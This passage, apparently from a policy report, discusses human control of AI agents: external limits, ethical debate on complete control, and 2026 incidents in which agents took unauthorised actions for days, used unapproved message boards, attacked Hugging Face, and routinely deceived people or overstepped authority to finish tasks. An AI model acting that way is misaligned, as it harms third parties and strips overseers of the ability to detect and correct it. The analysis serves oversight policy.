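An official who expects AI to take orders as a soldier does may be satisfied once a person has the authority to say "stop" and the system acknowledges the command. Developers can, like good commanders, check how the agent behaves after it acknowledges the order. They can also enforce the most important limits outside the agent, as Sahoo proposes, so that the limits hold even if the agent ignores an order. AISI (2026) similarly says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

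### Whether more control is better

Pilots rarely want less control of an aircraft, or security managers less control of their data. Nuclear locks and the STPA exercise with the monitoring agent are exceptions, because tighter control could itself cause harm in both.

More control can also be harmful, depending on who has it. A system that always obeyed would obey a criminal or a dictator too. Policymakers who count every increase in a developer's power over its models as a gain in safety overlook what the developer, or anyone who takes its place, might do with that power.

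Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, objects on ethical grounds that Bostrom and Russell write as if having as much control over AI as possible were good and losing it were bad. But people do not value every kind of control. They usually admire self-control, and they condemn a slave owner's control over a slave. Nyholm therefore asks when complete control over robots and AI is clearly good, and when there is something wrong with wanting it. He is especially concerned with humanoid robots, because complete control over a machine that looks like a person may represent complete control over a person.

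According to Chin and colleagues, Vacek replied in 2023 that considerable but limited control over AI is desirable. Considerable control over another person is often acceptable, so controlling a robot is not wrong merely because the robot represents such control. Parents, for instance, control much of what a small child does, and few people object.

Vacek's reply is convincing on symbolism. The agents in the July incidents had no bodies and resembled nobody, so an objection based on appearance hardly applies to them. But if AI systems had interests of their own, control could wrong them, whatever they looked like. Chin and colleagues' proposed definition of control avoids much of the dispute, since it does not require people to control every AI system.

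### Risks that seem too manageable or too sudden

Comparisons with aviation and engineering can make the risk seem more manageable than it is. AISI's response looks excellent when timed from the alert on 28 July, because containment took an hour. But the agents' unauthorised actions had begun on 25 July, so detection could have taken up to three days. According to an OpenAI presentation cited by METR, OpenAI's agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. An off switch is of little use during such a delay because nobody knows to use it. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that companies moved quickly to restrict their agents after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the agents can do.

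Other comparisons make the risk seem more sudden. A warhead explodes in an instant, and a pilot may have ten seconds to prevent a crash. Officials with these examples in mind may expect people to lose control of AI at a single moment, and prepare mainly for that. The July incidents lasted for days, and ordinary obstacles, such as a maintainer refusing a piece of code, got in the agents' way. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents stopped at about the same time on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and their attack lost most of its momentum. If people come to depend on AI gradually, there may never be a single moment at which they lose control.

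The evidence on motive also fits poorly with a sudden seizure of power. Before the July incidents, METR (2026) had found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority to complete the task, or to appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. In both July incidents, the agents were likewise trying to complete a task, either passing a test or finishing an exercise. Such behaviour can still be dangerous. AISI judged that several attempts in its own test had come close to succeeding, and that human vigilance had stopped them where no reliable technical barrier existed.
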